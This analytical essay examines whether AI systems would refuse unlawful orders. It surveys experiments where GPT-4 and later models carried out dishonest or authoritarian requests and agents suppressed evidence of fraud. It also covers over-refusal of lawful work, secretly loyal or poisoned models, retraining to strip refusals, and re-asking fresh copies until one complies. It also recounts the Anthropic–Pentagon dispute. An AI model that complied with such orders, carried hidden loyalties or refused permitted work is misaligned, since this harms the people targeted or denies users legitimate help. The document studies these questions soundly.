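Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters in Seoul because nobody would tell him what they were for. An AI system with his job might have cleared them at once. Researchers have begun to test how AI systems respond to improper instructions. Most of these tests use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In these tests, an *agent* is the person or machine that carries out the instruction. Some AI agents can edit files and send messages as well as answer questions.

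### Told to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines directly, using two games in which players can earn more by lying. In the first, a player privately sees ten rolls of a die and earns one cent for every point she reports. An honest player makes about 35 cents, and a player who always reports a six makes 60. In the second, a player earns money by sorting odd and even numbers, declares her income, and gives the Red Cross 35% of the amount she declares, so she keeps all of any income she hides.

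Köbis and colleagues first examined how honest people are when a machine reports die rolls for them. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls. About 75% were honest when they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, and about half were when they chose the data that would train it. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers think the vaguer methods let people cheat without explicitly telling the machine to. A commander who gives an AI system a target, such as a number of arrests, could avoid responsibility in the same way.

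In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and human and machine agents carried them out. The human agents could earn a bonus by following the instructions. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. People obeyed fully dishonest instructions, such as "please cheat for the maximum", less often than GPT-4 did. In the die-roll game, people obeyed 42% of these instructions and GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax game, people obeyed 26% and GPT-4 obeyed 61%.

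The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so the wording of the instructions doesn't explain it. Other models behaved much like GPT-4. In a follow-up to the die-roll study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the dishonest instructions and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Köbis and colleagues suggest that many people gave up money to avoid seeing themselves as cheats, a motive that machines don't have.

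The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding guardrails, which were short messages against dishonesty. One message appealed to fairness, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited it. Each message was placed either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's message. Most versions reduced cheating but usually didn't end it. The flat prohibition worked best, and it was most effective at the end of the participant's message. This method would be hard to use to restrain a government, because someone would have to foresee the particular wrong and insert a ban into the commander's own orders.

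We can apply these rates to the earlier example of an illegal order that needs five offices to comply. If five people each obeyed 42% of the time and decided independently, all five would obey about 1% of the time. Five machines that each obeyed 93% of the time, also deciding independently, would all obey about 70% of the time. If the machines were copies of one model and always gave the same answer, all five would obey 93% of the time.

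These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They may overstate how often real officers refuse, because a human agent in the experiment risked a small bonus, while an officer who refuses may lose his career or his freedom. But many people who would lie about a die roll would refuse to hurt someone. The developers have since replaced all four models, so the rates for machines are out of date.

### Requests that would help a dictator

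Newer models have been tested on requests much closer to those people worry AI enforcers would receive. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall drew on the methods of past authoritarian governments to write 138 scenarios. They included officials who wanted to spy on citizens or spread disinformation, and company executives who wanted to find and target their critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, starting with plain requests. Hall gave all of them to five models, and other AI models graded the answers out of 5. He counted a grade of 4 or more as resistance, meaning that the model had refused or had meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request.

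Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. GPT-5.4, for example, refused to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers. Grok 4 designed a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". DeepSeek V3.2 produced a scoring scheme that punished citizens for joining unauthorised protests. All five models almost never refused when a request's purpose was clear only from the surrounding material.

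Hall has since extended the test. The new round had nine levels and 103 held-out scenarios, which developers had presumably not used in training. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post by Live in the Future, copied the results that his project had published for 20 models by 20 July 2026. The table compares older and newer models from the same developers.

| Developer | Older model | Resisted | Newer model | Resisted |
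| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 25.2% | Grok 4.5 | 66% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

The best newer models also resisted most requests with a hidden purpose, which none of the five models tested in March did. Some figures may be wrong. The same post reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request, which is hard to reconcile with its overall score of 0%. But the models differ so much that a few errors would not change the overall result. A government that wanted help with repression could choose a model that provides it.

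Part of the improvement may come from training on this kind of question. In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall wrote that Anthropic now uses his test to train Claude as well as to evaluate it. He welcomed this but also wanted new scenarios that developers could not see in advance.

The overall scores also don't show whether a model's willingness to help depends on who the victim is. A model might refuse to help a ruler against most of the population but agree to help him against a small, unpopular group, which would leave that group as exposed as C was in the three-group model. *PowerBench* (2026), a newer test, measures how far models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on who asks, in which language, and whom the request affects.

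### Orders that are unlawful only in context

Officials seldom announce that an order is illegal, and the act they order is often routine. When ICE officers arrested Ramon Quintero Alvarez outside the detention centre in Colorado, the arrest was unlawful because a judge had just ordered his release. To refuse an order to make that arrest, an agent would have to know about the ruling and understand what it required.

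*Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether AI models refuse ordinary tasks when circumstances make them unlawful. Its four scenarios come from corporate law and involve tasks such as editing documents, trading stock, requesting payment and approving communications, which become unlawful because of, for instance, a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing. The researchers tested models as chatbots and as agents, and compared them with a human baseline. The best models consistently did the lawful tasks and refused the unlawful ones. Models that reason before answering did better, as did models working as agents. But performance varied widely between models and scenarios, and some models also refused lawful requests.

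Other tests found much less resistance. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, placed 16 recent models in a scenario where they could suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. Most did, though some firmly resisted. Aithos built a test in which an AI agent can reach its goal only by breaking a particular law. Three AI judges grade the agent's actions, and human experts, including lawyers, review the verdicts. In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, average compliance was 31%. It rose to 44% when researchers explicitly told the agents to follow EU law, and the best model reached only about 70%.

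These results probably differ from the ICML paper's partly because the tests were designed differently. Aithos steers the agent towards a violation, so its figures measure how agents behave when obeying the law means failing at the task, which is usually the position of enforcers who receive an unlawful order.

People may not behave better than AI agents when the wrong is less obvious than cheating. *ScrapeBench* tests whether agents will scrape websites, or copy their contents automatically, when the websites forbid it. Most agents complied with the ban less than 5% of the time, and the 180 people tested complied at about the same rate. This conflicts with the idea that machines are always more willing than people to break rules, but it doesn't undermine the findings of Köbis and colleagues. Many people probably don't think copying a website is wrong, so they would have felt little of the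 moral discomfort that stopped people from cheating at dice.

In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 98.8% of the scraping jobs on websites that did not prohibit scraping, and people refused such jobs far more often than the AI agents did overall. Refusing lawful orders can also harm people who lack power. The students at Little Rock needed paratroopers who would obey the president, and a machine that refused every order involving soldiers and a crowd would have left them outside the school.

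Hall describes a related objection to building refusal into AI. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or the beginning of censorship, and the model often has too little information to tell which. If the developer trains it to refuse in doubtful cases, a private company is in effect overruling an elected government. Hall thinks the objection is partly right. He wants models to be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and he wants laws and contracts to specify when they should act on it.

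### Military rules and military buyers

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the main public test of military AI, contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. It does not measure whether AI systems refuse unlawful orders. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the unit may attack only if it takes feasible precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

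The 21 models did fairly well, with average scores between about 81% and 95%. They did worse on the treatment of detainees and prisoners, who depend especially heavily on their captors following the rules. Every question has a lawful answer, so Johns and colleagues counted any refusal as a failure, and no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the rules. A model needs that knowledge to refuse the right orders, but it is far from enough, because a model can know that an attack is unlawful and still help to carry it out.

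Military users have reasons to want fewer refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), written for a company that builds military AI, reports that public models refuse many legitimate military questions and that the company removed most of the refusals from one of its own models. An owner who can do this can probably remove useful refusals too.

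### Rules that deserve no obedience

Even an AI enforcer that never broke the law would protect people only as well as the law did. It would have enforced the Nuremberg laws in Germany outside Upper Silesia, and segregation in the American South.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish good rules from bad ones. They used an AI model to generate 1,290 cases in which someone asked for help getting around a rule. In a control group, the rule was fair. In the rest, the rule clearly didn't deserve to be followed because the body behind it had no right to impose it, it was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. In one case, a journalist under authoritarian censorship asked for help evading it.

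The researchers tested 18 versions of models from seven families. The models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade a bad, indefensible rule and 4.2% of the requests to evade a fair one. In the other bad-rule cases, they refused or failed to give usable help. Some of the bad-rule requests called for dangerous knowledge, which gave the models a separate reason to refuse, but they also refused 59.6% of the requests that did not. In more than half of the bad-rule cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they usually still declined to help.

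Hall's tests and those of Pattison's team both included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, so we can compare how these models treat rulers and the people they rule. GPT-5.4 refused every direct request to help with an authoritarian project, but its versions also refused about nine in ten requests for help evading an indefensible rule. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct authoritarian requests. It helped people evade 58% of the bad rules, but also a third of the fair ones. For these two models, refusal seems to reflect general caution more than judgment about who is in the right. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing good rules from bad ones, though no model did it well.

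AI models may give the least help to people living under repressive governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about restrictive governments and 14% of requests about permissive ones.

Pattison and colleagues, however, tested only requests for help resisting, such as a journalist asking how to evade a censor. A model that refuses such a request might also refuse to do the censoring. The results are therefore better evidence about how AI treats people who resist than about how it would behave as an enforcer.

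### Whether machines would refuse less than people

Studies have not settled whether AI enforcers would refuse unlawful orders less often than people. Köbis and colleagues found that AI systems refused much less often, but they used older models and small sums of money. *ScrapeBench* found people and AI systems about equally likely to break a rule. Neither study involved an order to use force, and none of the other studies gave the same unlawful order to both an AI system and soldiers or police officers. Results from Hall's project also suggest that the answer depends heavily on which model a government uses.

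Most of these tests used models that anyone can buy or download. A government may use a version with different training and instructions, and outsiders may never be able to test it. No test had a real victim. Models also sometimes show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, and Aithos asks its judges to record those signs. A model that behaves well because of that suspicion may behave worse in real use.

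A smaller problem is that AI models did much of the grading, and they could share the blind spots of the models they were judging. Pattison and colleagues had two people check 200 of their AI judge's verdicts, and the people almost always agreed with it about whether a model had helped. Hall planned a similar check but had not done it when he published his first results.

The owner's ability to change the model is a more serious limitation. Hall writes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. One of Meta's models refused much more than an earlier one, but a developer could also train a model to refuse less. Commanders also replace human officers, but finding loyal replacements takes time and some of them may refuse too, whereas an owner can retrain a model once and install it everywhere.

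Owners may also want a compliant model. In an additional experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a human or machine agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents of both kinds and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

A commander whose order is refused could ask again, even without retraining the model. Suppose a model refuses an order nine times out of ten, and the commander gives the order to ten fresh copies, worded differently each time. If their answers were independent, all ten would refuse only about 35% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because copies of one model are likely to answer alike. But human officers can warn each other about an order, while a fresh copy has no record of earlier refusals.

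Accountability might still be easier in one respect when orders go to machines, because instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person, as Köbis and colleagues point out. A commander who expects to stand trial has reason to worry about a written record of everything he asked for, unless he also controls it.

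## Who commands enforcement when AI carries it out

President Yoon could not make Colonel Cho drag legislators out of parliament, even though he commanded every soldier in Seoul. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and some of those people have refused orders they thought wrong. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him could stage a coup without persuading anybody. Afterwards he could also replace the allies who had helped him.

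An army's machines could be loyal to one person openly or secretly. A head of state is often the lawful head of the army, so he has a respectable reason to insist that its machines obey him, and in a war few people would want to delay their deployment. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. The head of an AI company could instead have his systems build a hidden loyalty to him into each new generation, and an army could eventually buy one of these systems. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons or hack an army's machines.

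### How much force still needs people

Seoul and medieval Venice support the premise that rulers have depended on people who could refuse orders. But this check was always weaker against orders that a few willing officers could carry out, such as the re-arrests in Colorado. Replacing human enforcers with AI would therefore remove a strong protection against coups and a much weaker one against the routine mistreatment of unpopular people.

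Rulers still need human enforcers. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all the routes to a coup they described required AI far more capable than any that existed then, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI has advanced quickly since, but people still make arrests, guard prisoners and clear buildings. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. These figures concern cost and don't show that a robot could get past barricaded doors and carry out 190 resisting legislators.

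Even a partly automated army could be dangerous, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. But those coups worked because the rest of the army stayed out. A few battalions of robots would still face human soldiers who might fight them, so even after the plotter stopped needing people's help, he would have to worry for some time about what they would do.

The office work of enforcement is easier to automate than soldiering. It includes finding the people a ruler wants arrested, deciding which of them to pursue and checking that officers followed orders. Suppose software that never refused took over three of the five offices in the earlier example. With a 24% chance of refusal in each of the other two, the chance that anyone refused would fall from 75% to about 42%, well below the level needed to deter the ruler in that model. Software that tracked the remaining officials could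 lower it further, because an official who quietly loses a file relies on nobody noticing. Enforcement could therefore become much more obedient before any army has robot soldiers.

### Cameras that find people for the police

China offers the best earlier evidence on what this kind of software does for a government. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined data on local unrest with records of what Chinese authorities bought from AI companies. Unrest led local governments to buy more facial recognition, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The researchers used changes in the weather, which affect whether people gather outdoors, to help separate cause from coincidence.

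The study suggests that software can weaken resistance to enforcers. It doesn't show machines replacing them, because human police still made the arrests in those places. People who expect a camera to identify them are less likely to join a protest, and each person who stays home makes protest riskier for the rest. In the three-group model, this would make groups A and B less willing to help C, even if no officer became more obedient.

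American immigration officers use facial recognition to decide whom to arrest, and it contributed to the mistaken arrest of Nain Vasquez Gonzalez. In 2025 Representative Bennie Thompson told the news site 404 Media that, according to ICE officials, an officer could treat a match from the agency's phone app as definitive and ignore a birth certificate. If officers work that way, the software in effect decides whom to arrest and the officer only carries out the decision. He has little reason to refuse, because nothing looks wrong to him. Whoever maintains the database then largely commands the arrest, and a judge who frees someone needs both the database and the officers' orders to change.

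### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, fought openly with its own government over who would set the limits on military AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

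Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

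The department replied that commanders had to know their software would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, testified that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The worry about refusals had some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, adds that Claude had refused some government requests about threat assessments and intercepted material describing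 violence.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

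Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Agencies began to comply the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

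Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The statute in her case concerns an "adversary" who might "sabotage" a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company such an adversary. She wrote that the department could buy its AI from any supplier but could not use this law to punish a critic.

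The federal appeals court in Washington, which dealt with the other statute, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

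On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. This statute is broader and covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works. In the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. She thought the law does not let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly.

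Both rulings stood in late November. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

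Anthropic had considerable power of its own. It had just gone public at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and parts of the government still wanted its newest cybersecurity model. Its partial success in court is therefore weak evidence of how law protects people who lack power. The people Anthropic's limits were meant to protect, such as Americans who might be surveilled, were not parties to the case. The case also doesn't show how an AI supplier would respond to an unlawful order, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic objected that the law allowed too much surveillance.

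The dispute shows that an AI supplier can delay a government that depends on it, as Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters, but can't stop that government for long if a competitor will do the work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the government gave itself six months to phase Claude out, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed.

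### Who can command a machine

When a soldier carries out an order, his superior commands him and can discipline or replace him. Several organisations may share that kind of power over an AI system:

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Train the system to obey or refuse, or build in a hidden loyalty | Make a government install it |
| Operator, such as a contractor that runs it | Write its standing instructions, connect it to databases or weapons, cut off access | Retrain it, unless the developer hands over the model |
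| Agency | Give it orders and choose the supplier | Get a refused order carried out, unless another machine or a person will do it |
| Court | Declare an order unlawful and demand records | Stop the machine, unless somebody passes on the ruling |
| Whoever holds the update rights | Replace the system or its rules everywhere at once | Hide the change from anyone able to inspect the new version |

One organisation can hold several of these positions. Once Claude was running on its systems, the Pentagon held most of them. Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down. Its ban on surveillance was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before they use it.

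These facts forced the government to change its argument. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. By the summer, the government said its real concern was that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". This is the fear of secret loyalties that Forethought describes, raised here by a buyer. It is reasonable in principle, since nobody can yet inspect a large model and be sure what it will do. Judge Lin objected that the same fear applied to every supplier of such models, and that the government had no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than the others to poison one.

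The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic could control Claude, but their descriptions can both be right. Lin described the usage limits as purely contractual, while the appeals court said the company builds restrictions into the model. A contract could not stop the Pentagon from asking Claude to analyse Americans' messages, but Claude's training could still affect whether it complied. The developer can influence the model's behaviour through training before delivery, but the buyer has nearly all the control afterwards.

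### From a right to a machine

When Ramon Quintero Alvarez was re-arrested in Colorado, the officers waiting outside had to decide that day whether to respect the judge's order. If a machine had guarded the door and detained anyone on a list, someone would have decided months earlier whether a judge's order removes a name from the list and whether a field office director can put it back.

If the court's order changed the list directly, Quintero Alvarez would have gone free without anyone's goodwill. If only the agency could edit the list, the judge would still depend on the agency, but no officer would have to explain the arrest in court, as Nichole Black did. A judge can question the person who wrote a machine's rules, but that person may work for a contractor in another state and never have heard of the detainee.

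A ruling can also take effect faster through a machine than through people. A telephone call to the ministry failed to keep M off his plane. A boarding system that a judge could freeze would probably have kept him in London. But somebody at the ministry or the airline would surely have had the power to lift the freeze, if only to correct mistakes, so M's safety would have depended on who held that power.

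### Machines that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the person they work for orders them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their masters whenever they could get away with it. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents, as it does on police officers, without giving the agents rights. They worry especially about agents that work for governments, since these could replace the officials who now refuse illegal orders.

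Law-following AI is a direct answer to the relocation claim, because the machine would follow the law even when its commander ordered otherwise. It also fits the Pentagon's stated desire for AI for every lawful purpose. But someone or something has to decide what the law requires. If the agency's own lawyers decide, a law-following machine is no harder to command than an obedient one. If the machine decides, it will sometimes face questions that divide judges, such as whether the American government may deny bond hearings to detained immigrants.

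A narrower rule would require the machine to obey any court order that applies to it until a higher court lifts that order. This rule would be easier to build and to check. It would not require taking a position on immigration law, and it would have covered M, Quintero Alvarez and the men on the planes to El Salvador. It would still leave some disputes, such as whether Judge Boasberg's spoken instruction counted as an order, and it would not protect people who never reach a judge.

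Whoever can retrain or replace the machine can remove the rule. A legislature could make that harder by banning government agencies from using machines without the rule and refusing to fund such machines. It could later repeal the ban, but it would have to do so publicly and before the machines could be used unlawfully, which would give opponents more warning than a private phone call to a commander would.

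### Rules, records and keys

Developers can also publish rules about what their models will not do. Forethought recommends rules against helping with coups, both in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in contracts with governments. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the constitution does not fully apply to some of the company's specialised models. The company's leaders can rewrite it, and an owner with a copy of a model can train the model not to refuse. Publishing the rules helps mainly because outsiders can test a model against them and notice when the rules change. Davidson and colleagues also want independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, though they warn that the auditors' AI may be weaker than the inspected company's.

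Records of what officials ask a machine to do would help courts and legislatures only if those officials don't control the records. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. If an agency holds the only copy of its records, it can delete them or stop keeping them. A better design would send each entry to a court or a legislative committee as the system creates it. The agency could still cut the connection, but the recipients would see a gap and could ask about it. They would need permission to read secret material and enough staff to notice what matters in it.

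Another safeguard is to require several people's consent before machines use force. Forethought suggests that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy their systems from more than one supplier. Suppose three officials decide whether to allow each use of force, and each would independently approve an illegal use 60% of the time. Requiring all three to approve would block about 78% of illegal uses. But if each official would also wrongly refuse or be unreachable in 5% of genuine emergencies, the same rule would block about 14% of lawful uses. Requiring only two approvals would block under 1% of lawful uses but only about 35% of illegal ones.

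These figures assume that the three keyholders decide independently, which is unlikely if one man appointed them all. Who holds the keys matters as much as how many there are. If Governor Faubus had held one in 1957, no paratroopers would have gone to Little Rock. Somebody can usually override the keyholders, as army headquarters overrode Colonel Kim in Seoul. His delay still mattered, so even a safeguard that a commander can remove in an hour may be useful against a plan that has to succeed that quickly.

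### AI for the commander's rivals

If courts, legislatures and opposition parties had AI as capable as the ruler's, they could expose his plans and defend their own systems. Forethought accepts that wide access would make it hard for a small group to take over, but worries that access will narrow. Training costs are rising, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Governments might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, only three companies had ever led one demanding science test.

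Competition between developers makes it less likely that one company could put its own secretly loyal systems throughout a government. But it also weakens each company's refusal, because the government can go to another company, as the Pentagon did. People who lack power would be safest if developers competed on everything except willingness to break the law, but a company has little reason to refuse unless a statute binds its competitors too.

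Courts and legislatures also need suppliers for their AI. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency that buys for the rest of the government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. When Trump gave his order six months later, the GSA told federal agencies that it was immediately suspending Anthropic's models on its own AI platform. A court that relies on a service the executive arranges could lose access in the same way, perhaps when it needs the service most. Giving courts and legislatures their own budgets and suppliers would reduce this risk.

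Better AI would help judges with work that now overwhelms them. It could sort thousands of detention petitions, check the government's reports against the government's own records and flag missed deadlines the same day. Schiltz's list of 96 violated orders could have been a running tally that any judge could check. But judges would still depend on marshals to carry out arrests, or on machines under the court's command.

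### The veto over elected governments

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They expect limits that a developer enforces through the technology to last longer, because the leader could not remove them single-handedly. But a limit that an elected president can't remove gives somebody else power over the president. If Anthropic had been able to switch off Claude during a battle, the Pentagon's complaint would have been far stronger.

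In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which had supported the Pentagon in court. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

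People who fear AI-enabled coups have their own reason to take this objection seriously, because company leaders are among those they fear most. A company that can make a model refuse a president's orders can also make it follow the company's. The objection is much weaker against limits that are public, narrow and known before the sale, because the government can still buy elsewhere, as Anthropic offered to help it do. The objection is stronger against a supplier that decides case by case, which Michael said Anthropic had proposed to do for exceptions. It would be strongest against a supplier that hid its restrictions.

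A statute could set the same limits without giving any company a veto. If Congress banned the use of AI to choose human targets without a person's approval, or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, every supplier would have to follow the same rule, and judges would interpret it. This would also address Amodei's complaint that the law had fallen behind. But the limits would then depend on the legislature, where a small unpopular group has few votes, so the ban would protect such a group best if it covered everyone, as the ruling in *Barnette* did.

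### Whether machines could be bound more firmly than people

AI enforcers might protect people who lack power better than human officers do, because they have no salary to lose, no family for a ruler to threaten and no ethnic group whose safety depends on the ruler's survival. They also don't get tired or forget deadlines. Officers can train for a whole career to be loyal to the constitution and still fail when it matters, while a tester can give a machine the same unlawful order a thousand times before anybody deploys it. Nobody knows whether the US Marshals would obey a judge or the president if they had to choose. A government could find out in advance what a machine would do, at least if the machine behaved the same way in the test as it would in use.

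If the machines were identical, a commander also couldn't get around one machine's refusal by asking another. In the earlier example, five officers who each had a 24% chance of refusing an illegal order, and could each carry it out alone, would almost never all refuse. Five copies of one model with the same refusal rate would all refuse 24% of the time if they always answered alike. At a refusal rate of 99%, the order would almost never be carried out. The same uniformity makes a bad model more dangerous, because all five copies would obey.

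Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They think there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law, and that even powerful leaders have reason to want this as long as they don't know who will command those systems later. Their reasoning resembles Weingast's pact, in which each group defends a rule because it could be the next victim. The reasoning works best before anyone has an advantage. A president who already commands loyal machines has much less reason to agree to a safeguard than one who fears that his successor will command them.

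Current tests of refusal mostly cover models that a developer chose to sell, not models that a ruler would choose to keep. The Pentagon itself tests each new version of Claude, which is a sensible way to find out whether it works in battle but a poor way to find out whether it would refuse the Pentagon. To find that out, a court or legislature would have to run its own tests on the version in use, and would need some way to know that nobody had replaced that version after testing.

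## Whether legal claims to AI wealth would hold without leverage

Workers get some of their protection from being able to stop working. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose that leverage, even if they became rich on paper. Suppose a former accountant lives on shares in an index fund, a pension and a government payment funded by taxes on AI companies. Her income may be higher than anything she ever earned, but it depends on other people honouring their records of what she owns and is owed, and nobody needs anything from her.

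People who own or command most of the machines might want to stop honouring legal claims to AI wealth, and so might AI systems that have come to pursue their own goals. People are the more immediate danger, because AI systems own nothing today and the law treats them as their developers' property. Much of the debate is about AI systems, but most of the arguments apply to both.

### A foreign country to retire in

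In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer their neighbours, so they mainly need a country whose people respect property rights. Hanson therefore cares more about whether robots and humans live under a law they both accept than about whether robots share human values. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, he expects people's savings to buy them "a comfortable if not central place".

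The philosopher David Chalmers described a different ideal, in which people can prove that AI systems, and any systems those AIs build, will always have benign values. Hanson answers in *Chalmers Reply #2* that this would require extremely strict control over every later generation. He thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. A reader objected that property is only a social and political convention, which is true, but a convention can be self-enforcing, as in Weingast's game.

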